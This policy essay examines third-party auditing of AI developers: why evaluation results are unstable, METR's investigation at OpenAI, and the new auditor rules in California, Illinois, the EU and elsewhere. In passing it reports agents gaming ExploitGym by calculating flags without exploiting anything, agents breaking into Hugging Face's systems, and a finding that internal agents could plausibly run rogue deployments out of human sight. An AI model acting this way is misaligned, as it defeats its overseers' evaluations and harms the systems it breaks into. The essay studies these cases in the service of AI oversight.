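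Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best that assessors achieve today, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more inside information and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth levels technically and organisationally impossible for now.

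Some of METR's work already goes beyond testing a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information such as how the companies used those models. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Tests of publicly available models alone could not have supported this conclusion.

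### The same model with different scores

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends as notoriously difficult to build. Even simple tests can give different results for the same model. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, compared three programs that ran the same multiple-choice exam. Meta's largest LLaMA model scored 63.7 per cent with one, 63.6 with another and 48.8 with the third. The programs differed in how they worded the questions and how they decided which answer the model had chosen.

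An agent's results also vary with its scaffold. The research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that changing only the scaffold could move scores on a well-known programming test by up to 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 15 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. An evaluator who gave each model a different scaffold could easily rank them wrongly.

The test itself may also be faulty. ExploitGym tests hacking skill by asking an agent to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If the true figure is 35 per cent, a model that solves 52 per cent of all the tasks in the intended way has solved 80 per cent of the possible ones (52 ÷ 65), so its score makes it look much less capable than it is.

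Grading, by contrast, can inflate scores. Agents worked out how to calculate ExploitGym's flags without exploiting anything. They believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained each flag, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one. An agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting calculated flags, which a working check would have rejected. ExploitGym scores reported by a developer and an outside evaluator could therefore measure very different things.

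### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The investigation that provided the details about ExploitGym's grading also shows how much an evaluator can depend on a developer even without charging it a fee. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms.

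| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models |
| Period covered | Dates chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Evidence | Records that OpenAI supplied, with no direct access to its systems |
| Analysis | Mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

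The credits probably threaten METR's independence less than its dependence on OpenAI for records does. METR cannot pay salaries with the credits, and their $400,000 value is less than 0.6 per cent of the $71 million it had just raised. METR could have bought credits itself, but only OpenAI could supply the records. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator again, much as a client can replace a strict auditor.

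METR acknowledged this pressure, disclosing that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few of the auditors in other trades have been this open about how a client relationship affects a report, but readers still have to guess which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

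The agreed scope also left out much of what an audit of the company would cover. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the planned remedies were adequate or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR listed these exclusions clearly, but someone who reads only that OpenAI had an independent investigation might still assume it covered these issues, just as buyers of certified products often overlook what the vendor left outside the evaluation.

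OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. Nobody outside the two organisations can check this, but the statement gives METR a way to object publicly if a developer removes something important.

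METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis because it had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR was relying partly on a model that was itself under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR caught no deliberate lying by the model but was not confident that it would have detected any.

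Analysing the records with a competitor's model could have reduced this risk, but OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send confidential records to a competitor. A model with downloadable weights could have avoided that problem by running on OpenAI's own computers. Even a less capable model could have rechecked a sample of the analysis.

More access also changed METR's findings. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit. If it had stopped after the two days originally planned, it would have published conclusions based on about a fifth of the transcripts.

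To check whether the larger set was complete, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so the check was not fully independent, but it would have exposed a careless selection of transcripts.

### Who may assess under the new rules

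Several governments now want developers to use outside assessors. The table sets out how their rules treat the assessors themselves.

| Rule | Who may assess | Who checks the assessor | What a careless assessor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Organisations that the state designates as having expertise, though developers need not use them | A state agency | The designation |
| California's AB 1405 | From 2029, only registered auditors may do covered audits | The same agency, and the accountancy board for accountants | Registration, with possible referral to the Attorney General |
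| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent third parties | None described | None described |
| Virginia's HB 797 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators, with no stated qualifications | None described | None described |
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators, usually chosen by the developer | No accreditation body, though the AI Office supervises developers | Future work |

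California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing risk. The bill, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish by 1 January 2028 what an applicant must prove and how the agency will decide whether to suspend or remove an IVO. Grounds to consider include misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

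The statute does not require developers to hire an IVO, but gives them a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer who wants that evidence needs an audit that meets the standard, but may have little reason to pay for a more thorough one. Clients of penetration testers face the same choice when they buy a "defensible" test.

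Developers may choose and pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the IVO still has an incentive to please a developer that might hire it again. Suppose an annual audit earns $2 million, and a critical report lowers the IVO's chance of being rehired from 90 to 60 per cent. The report then reduces its expected income next year by $600,000.

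The agency can examine an IVO's conduct, but SB 813 does not require it to inspect completed audits or repeat any tests. IVOs must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but need not include what their audits found. An earlier version, described in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a specialist AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law gives the job to an existing agency instead.

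AB 1405 comes closer to requiring a licence, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, a group that only tests whether a model can hack may not need to register.

The registry does not appear to test competence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the legislature's digest, which lists an annual fee, information about the auditor and rules of conduct, but no exam or review of past work. A client will therefore learn from a registration number that the auditor is listed and that people can report misconduct. AB 1405 requires auditors to display the number in advertising, and some clients may well mistake it for a mark of quality.

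Its rules of conduct are more useful. Auditors must not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and must sign a statement that they followed the law. A false statement gives the agency a specific violation to punish. But legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final digest mentions a ban only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who wants to work for the developer could write a favorable report and then apply for a job as soon as the audit is over.

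Accountants can avoid some of these requirements if they are in good standing with California's accountancy board. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board must investigate and report back. Accountants therefore answer to a board that has experience disciplining them but may not have experience with AI.

### Duties in Illinois, Virginia, Washington and Europe

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. The coalition helped word the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills. Its account mentions no licence for auditors and no penalty for poor work. *Illinois Ordered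 an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says the law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist.

A compulsory audit avoids one loophole in New York's hiring law, which let employers decide that they were exempt. It also creates customers who want a report only because they must have one. The thoroughness of audits in Illinois will depend heavily on how much access auditors actually get, because they have to find weak points that the developer already knows about.

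Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study licences for AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could reach lawmakers in early 2027. Connecticut authorised a voluntary trial of independent verification in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The state sets the safety outcomes, independent experts check products against them, and participating companies can advertise the result. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, was the official source of California's SB 813.

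At the federal level, the White House accord of 29 September commits developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to judge whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings. Desai, whose firm would gain if the accord favoured accredited assessors like itself, correctly points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore meet the commitment with a month of hostile testing, and another with a short review by a firm that had helped design its controls.

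Congress has also considered independent verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on such verification, alongside provisions on transparency and whistleblower protection.

The European Union regulates the developer more firmly than the evaluator. Its AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but Fortune (2026) notes that it does not explicitly require audits of how they do so. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. Signatories must generally bring in qualified independent evaluators and give outside evaluators free access to their models. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found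 none. The second exception could matter a good deal because so few experts are available.

The Act allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No comparable penalty applies to an evaluator who does shallow work. However, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, so it can recheck an evaluation the developer arranged. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that Europe appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June. If the AI Office used some of them to repeat a random sample of evaluations, evaluators would have to consider that someone else might find what they had missed.

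The Act also requires a "conformity assessment" for AI in high-risk uses such as lending. For most of these uses, including credit scoring, the provider can do the assessment itself, although Fortune describes it as external.

### Voluntary standards

Companies can also buy certificates that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how staff review them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a certifier is fit to certify.

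This puts a check on the assessor, which the White House accord lacks. But the certificate covers how a company is managed, not how a particular model behaves. A developer could hold regular risk meetings, document them properly and still release a model that helps people make weapons, if its tests were too weak to reveal the problem.

A newer scheme tries to combine the two kinds of evidence. Desai reports that the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, and the start-up AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company) are pairing SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly retesting is clearly better than an annual certificate because a developer may change its model several times a year. Readers of the SOC 2 report can still confirm who signed it but not how thoroughly the signer checked, which is the weakness that template reports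 exposed. An insurer that pays out when an agent causes harm has a reason to want strict tests, provided that the people who sell the certificate bear some of that loss.

### Proposals to supervise the assessors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the body that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose a programme to accredit auditors by level and speciality, standard contract terms meant to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

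Inspections seemed to improve financial audits, but the PCAOB's inspectors compare an auditor's working papers with settled standards, and AI auditing has few of these standards. The small number of frontier developers would also make it harder to keep clients anonymous in published findings. The PCAOB can publish a deficiency without naming the client because a large audit firm has hundreds of clients. If an AI auditor has only three, readers will probably guess which one the inspectors meant, and developers may press for the findings to stay secret.

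Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote such audits. His many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, which sell assurance. The paper states that not every author endorses every claim. People who do this work know it best, but they also stand to gain if developers must buy more of it.

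A second proposal addresses who chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The paper argues that safety claims now rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors the developers have selected. This overlooks government testing such as CAISI's, although CAISI also needs developers' agreement.

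The clearinghouse resembles the scheme that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat, but developers could choose whether to pay its fees. Those that expected a good result would have reason to join, while those with something to hide could stay out. Staying out could still be informative if customers and insurers learned to distrust developers that did so. In New York, however, job applicants could infer almost nothing from the absence of an audit.

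Tech Policy Press has published a related plan for a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit. Assessors would need a record of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and strong security of their own. The security requirement is sensible, because the fund would have to convince developers that their secrets are safe with unfamiliar evaluators sent into their offices. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

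In *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve them. Fathom believes competition among IVOs will create "a race to the top on evaluations". Developers might receive legal protection or cheaper insurance in return for taking part.

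IVOs would compete to be rigorous if the buyer had to pay for missed dangers, as an insurer does, but a developer that gets the same legal protection from any licensed IVO has reason to pick the least demanding one. In New York, cars were slightly more likely to pass inspection where there were more licensed garages to choose from. Fathom's model therefore depends on the state measuring how well IVOs detect problems and removing those that miss too many.

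### The case against early licensing

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that no objective standards or professional frameworks existed for judging an AI auditor's quality. She warned that registering auditors before they exist would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the uneven test results described above support its point about standards. If evaluators disagree about how to measure a model's hacking ability, an examiner has no agreed standard for grading them.

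The British government reached a similar view in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It plans to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, and to consider professional certification later. Certification has to wait until there are agreed skills to test, and accreditation of firms until there are agreed standards for their work. But a voluntary code has no penalties, so a careless assessor would lose nothing by ignoring it during the years of preparation.

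The interviews in *Going pro?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Groves works, also give reason for caution about rushing to issue more certificates. If outsiders cannot tell a rigorous certificate from a meaningless one, having more of them could leave buyers no better informed.

Licensing could also exclude some of the best evaluators. Suppose ten teams in the world can competently test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A state introduces a licensing exam on general auditing, which four of those teams and 16 accountancy firms pass. Only four of the 20 licensed evaluators can then do the test, and the other six competent teams are barred from doing it there. A practical exam would avoid this, but someone would have to write it and replace it each time models improved.

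Established firms may shape the rules to suit themselves. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know what auditors could realistically examine, but have reason to keep the examination short. The head of the audit firm BABL AI, who also represented an association of algorithm auditors, testified in favour of an early version of AB 1405. A requirement that suits existing audit firms, such as a costly certificate or several years' experience, could keep out a small group with better methods.

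The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A weak audit that helps a developer in court, as SB 813 might allow, could leave an injured person worse off than no audit.

These objections apply mainly to licences that claim to certify skill. They are much weaker against rules on honesty, which do not require agreement about the best way to test a model. An evaluator can state truthfully which version it tested, how many attempts it made, who paid and what the developer removed from the report. A regulator could already punish false statements about these facts, and the disclosures would give later examiners some of the evidence they need to work out which methods find the most problems.
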